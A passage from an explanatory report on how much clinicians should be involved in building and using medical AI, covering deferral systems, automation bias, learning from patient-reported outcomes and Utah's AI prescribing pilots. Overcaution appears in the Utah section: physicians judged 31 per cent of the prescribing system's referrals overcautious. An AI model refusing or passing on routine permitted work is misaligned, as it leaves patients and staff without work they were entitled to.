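Clinicians can make corrections of this kind only if they can see what is wrong. A pen mark is easy to spot on a map of the image areas that influenced the model, but a difference in brightness between two makes of scanner affects the whole image. A map that highlighted the lungs would look reassuring even if the model were responding to the scanner.

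## The case for keeping a clinician at the decision

Experts who help build a model can correct only the faults they notice before a hospital starts using it. Supporters of keeping a clinician at the decision expect some faults to get through, and they want someone who knows the patient to be able to catch them. Because this argument concerns how a model is used, it applies whether or not experts helped build it.

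### Different mistakes, missing facts and responsibility

A model and a clinician may make mistakes on different patients. If so, a good way of combining their answers could be more accurate than either alone, even when one is clearly better overall. A radiologist who is less accurate than a model can still improve the result by being right about some of the patients the model gets wrong.

Clinicians also know things that never reach the model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a junior kidney doctor described AI's "observational blind spots", such as subtle changes in a patient's mental state or swelling from retained fluid. This argument is weaker in fields like breast screening, where most of the evidence is in the image.

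Responsibility is another reason to keep a clinician at the decision. In *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma. All 17 thought that a physician must make the final decision and take responsibility for it, and only one could imagine this ever changing. They seemed more worried about their patients than about their jobs. One dermatologist could hardly imagine a patient accepting a diagnosis because an AI system had produced it, though the dermatologists hadn't asked their patients. None of the 17 had used AI in the clinic, so they were describing what they expected.

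One dermatologist insisted that AI could never make the final diagnosis, but also said they would remove a mole they did not think was melanoma if the AI classified it as one. That is sensible, since a missed melanoma can kill and removing a harmless mole usually does little damage. But the AI would then in effect make the decision whenever it flagged a melanoma.

Medical associations express the same view in their terminology. The American Medical Association (AMA) passed its first policy on AI in 2018 and used "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". It had explained this choice to its board a month earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. A year after the policy passed, the World Medical Association also called "augmented intelligence" "a more appropriate term" in health care (WMA, 2019).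 Its current statement, WMA (2025), adds a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, which requires a licensed physician to review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects care. In June 2026 the AMA adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

These associations represent doctors, so their statements are better evidence of what the profession wants than of what helps patients. The WMA also accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" if people remain accountable. That is hard to reconcile with having a physician review every output. The difference matters because some ways of sharing decisions save time by leaving cases unreviewed.

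### Ways of sharing a decision

AI can act as a second reader while at least one person still reads every mammogram. In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, one after the other, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. If AI replaces the second person, a radiologist reads the mammogram and the software then assesses it separately. If they agree, the result stands, and if not, another radiologist decides.

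AI can also do triage by deciding how many radiologists read each case. The software scores each mammogram first, then one radiologist reads the low-scoring ones and two read the high-scoring ones. If 900 of 1,000 mammograms went to one reader and 100 to two, radiologists would do 1,100 readings instead of the 2,000 needed if two read every mammogram. The risk is that only one radiologist would see a cancer with a low score, and might miss it.

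When a clinician and an AI model both assess a case, the hospital has to choose when to show the AI's advice. Showing it first is quick, but it can steer the clinician towards the same answer. Clinicians can instead record their own judgement before seeing the advice, then decide whether to change it. This takes longer, but it preserves an independent opinion and shows how often the advice changed it. Some of the dermatologists wanted to use AI this way, as a colleague who could check a diagnosis they had already made.

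The order also matters when whoever goes first passes on only the uncertain cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study, tested both orders on chest X-rays of patients who might have a severe form of lung failure. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent when the AI went first and 82.4 per cent when the physician did. The AI alone scored 84.7 per cent and the physicians alone 80.8 per cent. The margins of error overlapped, but the ranking is plausible because the physicians were less accurate than the AI and, when they went first, decided every case they felt sure about.

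In another design, the AI produces a draft that the clinician edits and approves, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan or a note for the patient's record. The clinician can correct an outline with quick clicks or scribbles. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Yazhou Zhu, 2026) cites a test in which 16 imaging researchers outlined structures more efficiently with one such tool. The testers had shown them the correct outlines beforehand, so the test did not measure how well they would judge an unclear boundary themselves. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* warns that errors in AI-generated notes could interfere with care, and the association recommends training clinicians before they use them. Findings missing from a draft are easier to overlook than errors in its text.

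### When to hand a case over

Under deferral, the AI should hand case x over to a clinician if

h(x) − c > m(x),

where h(x) is the probability that the clinician gets the case right, m(x) is the same probability for the model, and c is the cost of the clinician's time, expressed on the same scale. In the more general version that Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, describe, the system minimises the expected cost of errors plus the cost of deferring, which can differ from case to case.

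Suppose that four fifths of a hospital's cases are easy for the AI and the rest are hard.

| Cases | Share of all cases | AI is right | Clinician is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the AI | 80% | 95% | 90% | AI |
| Hard for the AI | 20% | 70% | 85% | Clinician |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | 89% | 93% with correct routing |

If 80 per cent of cases are easy and 20 per cent are hard, an AI that is right on 95 per cent of the easy cases and 70 per cent of the hard ones gets 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent right overall. A clinician who is right on 90 per cent of the easy cases and 85 per cent of the hard ones gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85 = 89 per cent. If the AI decides the easy cases and the clinician the hard ones, together they get 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93 per cent. Deferring to the clinician on the hard cases raises accuracy on them by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile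 as long as the hospital values that gain more than the clinician's time. Deferring on the easy cases would be a mistake even if it took none of the clinician's time, because it would lower accuracy on them by 5 points.

All this assumes that the system can recognise the hard cases. Suppose it hands over a share t of the hard cases and, by mistake, a share f of the easy ones. Overall accuracy, in per cent, is then

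90 + 3t − 4f.

With perfect recognition, t is 1 and f is 0, which gives an accuracy of 93. If the system can't tell the two kinds apart, t and f are equal and accuracy is 90 − t, so each extra case it hands over makes the result slightly worse. A system that handed over 60 per cent of the hard cases and 45 per cent of the easy ones would score exactly 90, and clinicians would have dealt with almost half of the patients for no gain in accuracy.

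Having a clinician review every case doesn't solve this problem. If clinicians always follow their own judgement, the result is 89 per cent. To reach 93, they would have to accept the AI's answer on the easy cases and overrule it on the hard ones, so they would need to recognise the hard cases themselves.

### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested CoDoC, a deferral system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC works on top of an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. The diagnostic AI scores how likely disease is in each image, and CoDoC uses only that score, not the image.

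To set it up, developers collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true answer from a biopsy or laboratory test. From these they estimate, for each score, whether the AI or the clinicians were more likely to be right. Few cases have exactly the same score, so developers smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped most when there were few past cases. The estimates give a range of scores in which clinicians are more likely to be right. Cases inside that range go through the normal clinical process without AI, and the AI decides the others alone.

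Developers also choose how to weigh sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system catches) against specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They don't factor in the cost of clinicians' time, so any time saved is a by-product.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Within 39 months, biopsies had confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them.

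| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting for fewer false alarms, CoDoC would have reduced the number of women called back for more tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper's summary gives the fall in false positives as 25 per cent, although the specificities in the table imply about 20 per cent. The other setting is harder to recommend because it would have found about one extra cancer and raised about twenty extra false alarms for every 2,000 women screened. The researchers still counted its specificity as no worse than the readers',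 because they allowed a margin of five percentage points.

CoDoC also helped when the AI was much worse than the clinicians. At a New York hospital, another developer's AI had a sensitivity of 86.7 per cent and a specificity of 70.0 per cent, compared with 96.7 and 84.5 per cent for the radiologists. With CoDoC, sensitivity stayed at 96.7 per cent and specificity rose to 90.9 per cent, while radiologists read about half as many cases. A weak model can evidently be useful if its answers are reliable within some range of scores. The test included only about 30 cancers, though.

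The results for tuberculosis were less favourable. Five commercial AI systems had scored chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a laboratory test, and all five did better than the radiologists. CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but did not improve the two best. The researchers then let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores and fit them to the same cases used to test it, an advantage it would not have with new patients. Even so, it barely improved either system. The radiologists may still have been right about some patients those systems got wrong, but the scores could not be used to identify those patients.

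CoDoC adapted to an American population on which its mammography AI had not been trained. After the researchers adjusted the deferral rule using local cases, the combination of AI and radiologists outperformed either alone. In the English data, CoDoC also referred more women over 70 to the readers, whose specificity for this group was much higher than the AI's, although it did not use age as an input.

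### What happens after a case is handed over

In all these tests, researchers combined old AI scores with old clinical decisions. They therefore assumed that clinicians would judge a deferred case just as they had judged it without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For one group, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions, and a few of its right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

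For conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI, 50 per cent when they saw the wrong prediction, and 55 per cent when the AI deferred. Deferring was therefore better than giving wrong advice, but clinicians failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment when the AI deferred, compared with 31 per cent without AI. They may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had been required to confirm beforehand that it was not. The rate of missed treatment rose by about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and only 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training might help, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

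The drop in accuracy from 62 to 55 per cent was not statistically significant. If it is real, deferral could be much less useful. In the worked example, a seven-point fall on the hard cases, from 85 to 78 per cent, would nearly halve the gain from correct routing, from 3 points to 1.6.

A system can also give clinicians help with the cases it hands over. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which a language model passes on uncertain cases with a written summary of the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. Sun and colleagues let their system choose between deciding alone, handing the case to radiologists, and handing it over with the AI's assessment. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0 per cent of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9 per cent, and the radiologists with AI 92.3 per cent. Ordinary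 deferral achieved 92.0 per cent, the same as the AI alone, while the system with three options reached 97.5 per cent and handed over 38 per cent of cases.

That is a large gain, but it came from a small dataset in which the researchers had to combine the readings of up to ten radiologists into one average reader. The system did equally well when it was given only the suspected disease and no information about the image. It had apparently learned which diseases to assign to the AI and which to radiologists, so it couldn't identify the difficult patients among those with the same suspected disease.

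### Why hard cases are difficult to recognise

Better estimates of uncertainty can save clinicians a lot of work. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two deferral methods for finding fluid around the lungs. The method that took uncertainty into account referred 36 per cent of patients to clinicians, while the other referred 69 per cent, and both had the same final score.

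But such estimates are least reliable for rare and unfamiliar cases, where deferral matters most. Yazhou Zhu points out that measures of how unusual a case is don't measure how likely the model is to be wrong. A system that relies on them will interrupt clinicians over odd but easy cases and miss confident mistakes on ordinary-looking ones. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) explains that developers fit deferral scores to data resembling the patients they expect, and that decisions about when to defer shift when the balance of sick and healthy patients changes.

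Language models also have trouble recognizing when not to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The models declined only five of those 38. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three language models the same 50 synthetic patients, each at four levels of detail. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, at least two of the models chose differently. One model, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all of it.

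### An assistant for kidney and pregnancy care

An interactive assistant leaves the whole decision to the clinician and is meant to make the evidence easier to check. Zhu and colleagues studied one called AICare with 16 clinicians, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics, at hospitals in China. AICare estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman pregnant with more than one baby will give birth early. Clinicians see a curve of the patient's estimated risk over successive visits and a list of the measurements that most influenced the estimate, and they can click on a measurement to see its history. A language model adds a written summary, and another screen compares the patient with other patients.

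Each clinician assessed ten real, anonymised cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. Nine clinicians used AICare first and seven used it second. With AICare, average workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on a standard 100-point questionnaire, and confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Both differences were statistically significant. The time per case hardly changed.

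The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight kidney clinicians, who gave 29 correct answers out of 40 with AICare (72.5 per cent) and 25 without it (62.5 per cent). The difference could easily be chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 correct answers to 20 out of 25, while the three juniors fell from 11 to 9 out of 15, but these numbers are too small to show that AICare helps one group and harms the other. Clinicians did find the work easier with AICare and felt surer of their answers. Without a clear gain in accuracy, that confidence could do harm by making them less likely to question a wrong estimate.

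Senior clinicians examined the evidence more actively, inspecting points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors, although the researchers had recordings of only three juniors. Some of this checking was useful. One doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the weight AICare gave to sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking. The checking also exposed errors. In one case, the written summary flagged a digestive disease that the patient's record showed as absent.

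### Learning from clinicians' corrections

When a clinician overrules a model, the hospital learns something it could use to improve the model. One of the dermatologists wanted developers to feed the outcome of every diagnosis back into the system, and the WMA calls for feedback and continuous monitoring after deployment. The usual method is to store the patient's data, the model's output and the clinician's final answer, and periodically retrain the model on these records. Some systems instead update after each correction.

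Clinicians' final answers are sometimes wrong, so a model trained and tested on them can learn their mistakes and appear more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians correct 40 of its 100 mistakes, approve the other 60, and overrule it on 20 cases where it was right. The stored answers are then right for 920 patients. A new model that reproduced them perfectly would be slightly more accurate than the old one, but it would have learned 60 of the old model's mistakes and 20 of the clinicians'. Measured against the stored answers, the old model would appear to be 94 per cent accurate instead of 90, and the new one would appear perfect. If clinicians then trusted the new model more and checked it less, they would catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

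Retraining can also teach a model local habits that aren't mistakes. If the doctors at one hospital draw generous outlines around tumours, the model will learn to do the same and may suit other hospitals less well. Clinicians who help develop a model try to keep such habits out, but unchecked updating can bring them back. Retraining can also bring back the asthma mistake. If doctors save the patients a model flags as high-risk, the next version could learn that such patients are safe.

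Yazhou Zhu considers it hazardous to update a model after a single correction that may be wrong, because the change can affect much more than the part the clinician edited. He proposes, but has not yet tested, limiting the size of each update, making it reversible, and applying a correction to later cases only if other readers independently make the same one. Developers can also check each new version on a fixed set of cases whose answers come from biopsies or later outcomes rather than from clinicians who saw the model's output. Such answers can take years to collect, as with the 39 months of follow-up in the English mammography data. With deferral, clinicians also need to review a random sample of the cases the AI decided alone, since nobody would otherwise correct its mistakes on them.

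## The case for less expert involvement and more automation

A model that learns from clinicians' answers can pick up their mistakes, which is a reason to involve experts less in development. An independent reason to involve them less in use is that a clinician who has to approve every output can become the slowest part of the system.

### Mistakes that experts share

During development, experts mainly supply labels. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' judgements can become faster and more consistent than any one radiologist. But if radiologists as a group overlook some sign of disease, their labels will omit it too, and training will penalise the model for responding to it.

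Asking more experts fixes only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose three readers each mislabel 10 per cent of images at random, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same image, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three instead make their mistakes because the same textbook taught them to ignore the same sign, they will mislabel the same images, and the majority will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time. A test set labelled by the same readers would hide these shared mistakes. They can also distort a model's rules, as happened when the clinicians in the EAML study underrated high urea.

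Labels also take a lot of expert time. At a minute per image, one radiologist needs more than 400 hours to label 25,000 X-rays, and having three radiologists label each image triples the total. Developers can sometimes avoid both problems by training the model on what happened to patients, or on what patients say about themselves.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint gradually breaks down, affects about 10 per cent of men and 13 per cent of women over 60 in the United States. Black patients report more pain from it than white patients do. Radiologists usually grade the damage on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients have much more pain than white patients with the same grade, which suggested that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.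 If so, surgery and physiotherapy would do little to relieve it.

In 2021, American researchers in computer science, economics and public health tested that explanation by training a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray the pain score the patient had reported for that knee, rather than the radiologist's grade. The score came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the leg. The data covered 4,172 people at several American sites who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers developed the network on 25,049 images from 2,877 of them and tested it on 11,320 images from the other 1,295.

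Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients whose X-rays got the same grade from radiologists, but 6.1 points among those whose X-rays got the same score from the network. The network's scores also accounted for more of the differences in pain between income and education groups than the radiologists' grades did.

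| Pain gap between | Size in points | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower- and higher-income patients | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network's score also predicted pain in general better than the grade did, though neither predicted it well. The score accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in pain and the grade for 10 per cent.

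The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did, even among patients of the same race. This suggests that it wasn't only recognising race from the image and predicting pain from that, a shortcut similar to the pneumonia networks' recognition of the hospital. The researchers also found no sign that it relied on a pattern peculiar to one recruitment site. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record accounted for only 73 per cent of the variation in the network's score, so it was probably using something in the images that radiologists don't write down.

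The choice of training patients also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on diverse groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The difference could affect who gets a knee replacement, since patients with higher grades are more likely to have one. The researchers counted knees with both severe pain and severe damage as likely candidates. Among Black patients, 11 per cent of knees qualified under the radiologists' grades and 22 per cent under the network's score, with the cut-off set so that both methods classed the same number of knees as severely damaged overall. This was a calculation on old records, so it can't show whether the extra patients would have benefited from surgery.

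A network that learned to copy the grade could hardly have explained much more of the racial gap than the grade's 9 per cent, however many X-rays it was trained on. Having more radiologists grade each image would not have helped either, because the grades would have become more reliable but the scale would still have left something out.

The study is weaker support for removing experts altogether. Somebody had to doubt the grade and decide that pain was a better target, and clinicians can contribute that kind of judgement at the start of development. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network used, so no clinician could check whether they made medical sense, and the network had yet to be tested on an independent population. Many diseases also have no equivalent of a pain score. For example, a pathologist usually has to identify the type of tumour because the patient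 can't report it.

### Clinicians' suspicions in the data

Even when the label comes from the patient, the inputs may come from clinicians, because hospital records are full of their decisions about which tests to order and which drugs to give. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well a model can perform using little besides these decisions.

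One study used billing data from 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals. A bill shows that a patient had a troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart attacks, but not the result. A neural network predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, using basic details about the patient and the admission, plus the first day's charges. A published benchmark model that used full medical records, including notes and test results, had scored 0.95. The billing model also scored lower than the benchmark in predicting stays of a week or more (0.82 versus 0.86) and readmission within 30 days (0.71 versus 0.77).

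The two models were tested on different patients, so the comparison is rough, but the billing model had the harder task. Its data stopped at midnight on the day the patient arrived, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. had only half an hour of charges. The benchmark had data from a full 24 hours and was tuned to two hospitals.

Doctors' orders are informative because doctors have reasons for them. A blood test in the middle of the night usually means that somebody is worried about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier work on white blood cell counts, in which patients who had normal results from tests at unusual hours were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal results.

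A model that relies on clues such as doctors' test orders may predict only what doctors already suspect. It can also keep rating a patient as high-risk because a doctor ordered a test for a dangerous condition, even after a normal result has led the doctor to rule the condition out. More automation would make such a model worse, because if software chose the tests, an order would no longer reveal a doctor's concern, and a model trained on doctors' orders would lose part of its signal.

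The researchers also trained a model only on patients who had come to hospital with heart attacks. It predicted the outcomes of later heart attack patients better than the general model, which was trained on far more admissions. The same order can mean different things in different illnesses, so the predictions seem to depend partly on a doctor making the diagnosis first.

But clinicians' suspicions can't explain all of the billing model's success. Demographic and provider information already accounted for most of the benchmark's performance, and many charges are for tests that nearly everyone gets. The objection also applies less to the knee study, because its X-rays were part of a research project, so having one was little evidence that a doctor was worried.

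### Automating the engineering

Software can also replace the engineers and leave clinicians to set the aim. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a clinician asks for a tool in ordinary language, such as one that marks fractures on wrist X-rays. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs, here Claude Opus 4.6) turns the request into a specification for the clinician to check. It then builds a first model and tries up to 30 changes, one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the model's score on a validation set. The agent never had access to the test images.

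The agent attempted 12 tasks. Six required only accuracy, and the other six had further requirements about how the model should work or what it was for. In most of the accuracy-only tasks, the agent's results improved after its first attempt. In telling melanoma from ordinary moles, sensitivity rose from 60 to 91 per cent, with specificity held at 80 per cent. In one of the wrist tasks, only 5 per cent of the training images had boxes drawn around the fractures, so the agent used an early version of its own model to draw boxes on others. This saved expert time and contributed to a modest gain on the test images.

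One of the more complex requests was for a second reader for small collapsed lungs that would rarely interrupt the clinician. The agent added a quiet setting, which cut false alerts at a hospital in Aachen from 2.6 to 0.7 per cent of normal lung tips. It also questioned some requests. When a clinician asked for a model to outline each heart chamber on chest X-rays, the agent explained that the chambers' boundaries are hard to see and recommended judging the model on its outline of the whole heart.

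The most informative task was detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A clinician pointed this out. The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent proposed building a drain detector from a small public dataset, and the clinician approved. The agent then used the detector's output to make the main model rely less on drains.

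With a clinician's guidance, the correlation between the model's predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07 on the original hospital's test images. On images without drains, the model had a higher AUC in every patient group than a model built without that guidance. At a hospital in Nagoya, Japan, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.90. This supports involving experts in development and weakens the cost argument against it, since the clinician only had to notice the problem and approve a plan.

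The agent also wrote a user guide for the pneumothorax model, and part of its reasoning is backwards. The default setting is meant to avoid false alarms, and at that setting the model finds only about 60 per cent of collapsed lungs. The agent justified the setting on the grounds that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to choose a setting that misses fewer cases, even if it raises more false alarms. A clinician would probably catch the mistake, but only by reading the guide with some care.

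The median wait for a first working model was 19.1 minutes for the straightforward requests and 16.9 minutes for the complex ones. These times exclude later tuning, which could take up to 15 hours (30 runs of 30 minutes). Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the agent with a human development team, so the study can't show that the agent's models are as good as the ones engineers would have built.

Six clinicians tried the system, and all found communication efficient and thought the agent understood their goals. They were more cautious about using the models on patients. Three said extensive external testing was needed first, although the paper's summary attributes this view to all six.

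### Screening where specialists are scarce

The case for removing clinicians at the point of use depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Automation has to match the specialist if one would see every patient promptly, but if many patients would wait for months or never be seen, a somewhat less accurate system can still find more disease.

Diabetic eye screening is the longest-established example. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, and many patients miss their yearly check. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result and the patient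 needs new photographs or a specialist. In the trial that supported the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, the system had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent. The trial still relied on expert readers of retinal images for the correct answers.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have eye disease that needs attention. Specialists who catch 95 per cent of cases but can see only 600 of these people would find 57 cases. If software with the trial's accuracy reached 900 people through their usual clinics, it would refer about 78 people with the disease and about 73 without it, so specialists would see about 150 people instead of 600. The software's advantage depends on reaching more people, because among the same 600 it would find about 52 cases.

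Automatic reporting of chest X-rays is meant to reduce specialists' workload. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report X-rays on its own when it is highly confident that they are normal. Radiologists read the rest, so this is a form of deferral.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has begun testing automation in treatment as well as screening. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a company for a limited time if the relevant regulator agrees. The office's first clinical pilot, with the company Doctronic, started in January 2026 and covers repeat prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it includes 191 common medicines, among them psychiatric drugs and birth control. The system can't prescribe a new medicine,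 change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

A second company, Nolla Health, went further in September by launching a pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The app uses photographs of the face and structured questions, and can choose only among pre-approved topical treatments.

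Both pilots reduce the doctor's role in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the stages for Doctronic.

| Stage | Doctronic: repeat prescriptions | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each one before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician approves each one beforehand (100 patients) |
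| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions soon after they are issued | A physician reviews prescriptions daily, after they are issued (500 patients) |
| 3 | Physicians check random samples | Physicians check a sample every week |

The first stage keeps a human in the loop during use. From the second stage onwards, a prescription takes effect before any doctor has seen it, which is full automation for that patient even if a doctor reviews the case later. Accounts differ on how much doctors would check in Doctronic's second stage. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 per cent sample, while the state's letter mentions no sampling until the third stage.

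The rules for failures are fairly detailed. Doctronic's system must refer a case to a physician if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can also request a physician. Nolla's must block or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that, in pilots like Nolla's, a severe adverse event must be reported within 24 hours and returns the system to full human review. Every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name, and patients keep their right to sue. The dermatologists who wanted a doctor to take responsibility for each diagnosis might find this odd, since in the later stages the named physician may never have seen the case.

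### What the pilot data can support

Before the launch, Doctronic gave regulators data comparing its system's treatment plans with physicians' plans in 500 urgent-care cases. The company reported that the plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases, according to Medical Economics (2026). Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the pilot's own data are more relevant.

In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the system recommended renewing the prescription in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In most of the disagreements, a second physician thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* explains that the system passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician for reasons such as a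 need for new laboratory tests. Physicians considered 31 per cent of these referrals overcautious. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's early slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other.

These figures are encouraging but weak. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also saw the system's recommendations before judging them, so automation bias could have raised the agreement rate. The state has since started an independent review. Agreement with physicians can show that a system behaves like them, but not that it does better, and it would miss any mistakes they share. The knee study avoided this problem by using patients' pain as the standard. For prescriptions, the equivalent would be whether patients stay well and keep taking their medicine. About three months into the pilot, the Utah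 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet.

The early figures give some idea of how much work automation could save. Out of 10,000 requests, the system would recommend renewal in 7,200 and refer 2,800 to physicians. With full review, physicians would deal with all 10,000. If they checked only a tenth of the renewals, they would deal with 720 renewals and the 2,800 referrals, or 3,520 requests. About 870 of the referrals would be overcautious, so making the system less cautious would save more work than abolishing the 720 sample checks. Doctronic has said it can make the system less cautious, but the state is in no hurry for that change.

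Sampling is much better at measuring common errors than at catching rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the 7,200 renewals would include about seven dangerous ones, and a 10 per cent sample would miss all seven nearly half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The threshold for leaving the first stage has a similar weakness. The state originally required 250 prescriptions in total from Doctronic, and later required 250 in each group of medicines, alongside other benchmarks. This is an improvement, but even if physicians found no dangerous error in 250 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent.

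### The dispute over the pilots

Doctors objected early to Utah's Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking Utah to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The American College of Physicians argued that renewals are often more complex than they look, because a request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or reacting badly to a drug. This is the best objection to treating renewals as paperwork. Doctronic's system does ask about side effects and whether the medicine is still working, but it relies on patients to notice and report problems.

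The state refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That was a fair defence of the first stage, but it doesn't show whether the later stages would be safe. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

The legal position is also unsettled. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may count as a medical device that needs FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene over the renewal pilot.

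Seven months after its launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in the first stage, in which physicians approve every renewal. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Nolla's is due to run until October 2027. In early October 2026, two further pilots, one for repeat prescriptions and one for pelvic floor therapy, had approval but hadn't begun.

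## Whether expert input improves performance on unseen patients

To find out whether clinicians should help build a medical AI model, researchers have to build it with and without their input and test both versions on patients from elsewhere. Such direct comparisons are scarce. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) looked for ways of developing clinical prediction models that hold up in new populations. Their search returned 1,761 articles, but they included only 18 papers in the review. Some of the methods relied on medical knowledge and others on data alone, and the team called for research comparing them.

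### Taking children off ventilators

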